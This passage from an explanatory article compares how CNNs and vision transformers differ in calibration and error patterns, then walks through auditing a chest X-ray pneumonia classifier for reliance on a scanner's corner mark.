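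| Hekler and colleagues, trained on labels | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| Hekler and colleagues, after rescaling | 0.016 | 0.021 |

Both studies used a ConvNeXt-Base trained on labels, but one model had almost four times the calibration error of the other. Calibration therefore depends on the particular trained weights, and is hard to predict from the architecture alone. The second study also used an older, less accurate ViT.

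The rescaling in the last row is *temperature scaling*, which divides all class scores by one number before the softmax. This changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Hekler and colleagues chose the number using ordinary ImageNet photographs, and it worked badly on very different images. The newer models they tested, including ConvNeXt, were underconfident, so the correction raised their confidence. On severely corrupted images, where accuracy had fallen, the higher confidence made one transformer, EVA, worse calibrated than before.

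Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two CNNs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two transformers on breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The CNNs were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. The researchers suggest that local filters suit standardised medical images, but they didn't test this explanation.

Equally well-calibrated models can still make different mistakes, so Vishniakov and colleagues compared errors on images that people had tagged with 16 complications, such as unusual poses or hidden objects. They divided the error rate for each complication by the model's overall error rate. For models trained with labels, the ratios averaged 1.43 for ConvNeXt and 1.45 for the ViT. For models trained with captions, they averaged 1.23 and 1.19, so architecture made little difference in either case. The caption-trained models still made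 more mistakes on these images, despite their lower ratios, because their overall error was more than twice as high. For ConvNeXt, the ratios imply error rates on these images of roughly 21% with labels and 41% with captions.

### Auditing an X-ray classifier for a scanner mark

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. One scanner prints a small white letter in a black corner of its images. That scanner serves the intensive-care ward, where 80% of patients have pneumonia, compared with 20% elsewhere.

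A network could ignore the lungs and output an 80% chance of pneumonia whenever it detects the letter, and 20% otherwise. On new images from the same hospital, it would be 80% accurate and have a calibration error of zero. It would also look robust to occlusion, because its output wouldn't change when someone covers the lungs. Good results on the usual tests can't rule out this shortcut in either family.

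The most direct test is to remove the mark and run the network again:

1. Paint the letter black, so that the corner looks like any other X-ray corner, and record the change in the pneumonia score.
2. Black out an equal area of another corner as a control. If the first edit lowers the average score by 1.5 and the control lowers it by 0.1, the letter accounts for about 1.4.
3. Paste the letter into unmarked images. A network that accepts either infected lungs or the letter may not change its answer when only the letter disappears, but its score for healthy patients will rise when the letter appears.
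4. Count how many diagnoses change, as Ghosal and colleagues did with backgrounds.

The auditor should compare scores before the network converts them to probabilities. In a two-class network, when the score falls from 8 to 5, the probability falls from 99.97% to 99.3%, which is easy to overlook.

This test works for both families because it needs only an edited image and the network's output. If the mark overlaps the body, the auditor should try several realistic fills. Dropping the ViT tokens that cover the mark also removes any tissue in those patches.

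Other checks help to find a suspicious cue or explain how the network uses it:

| Check | CNN | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | A good first look if the network averages its last grid, but one cell may cover both mark and tissue | Shows a rough location, but may not separate "pneumonia" from "healthy" |
| Attention map | Not available | Suggests what to test |
| Integrated gradients, added up over regions | Useful with more than one baseline | Useful with more than one baseline |
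| Internal test | Set a "letter" feature to zero, then read the weights leading into it | Set the feature to zero, then replace the outputs of the heads that carry it |

Lee and colleagues offer another map for both families, *c-RISE*, a version of RISE that isolates the evidence for one class.

With a ViT, the easiest mistake is to be reassured by an attention map that covers the lungs and not the letter. Hesse and colleagues found that self-supervised models with only a new final classifier relied on backgrounds more than supervised models did, even though self-supervised ViTs are known for attention that follows objects closely. A bright spot in an empty corner can also wrongly suggest that the model relies on that corner, because the spot may be a high-norm token. With a CNN, a coarse Grad-CAM map centred on the lungs can miss a small mark at the edge.

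Removing the letter shows only whether the network relies on the letter. The same scanner may also leave a characteristic contrast or noise pattern across the whole image, which the network could use instead. The auditor should therefore measure accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients from each scanner, and then on images from another hospital. Overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. On Waterbirds, the DeiT-B that Ghosal and colleagues tested was 85.9% accurate overall but only 44.6% accurate on its worst group.
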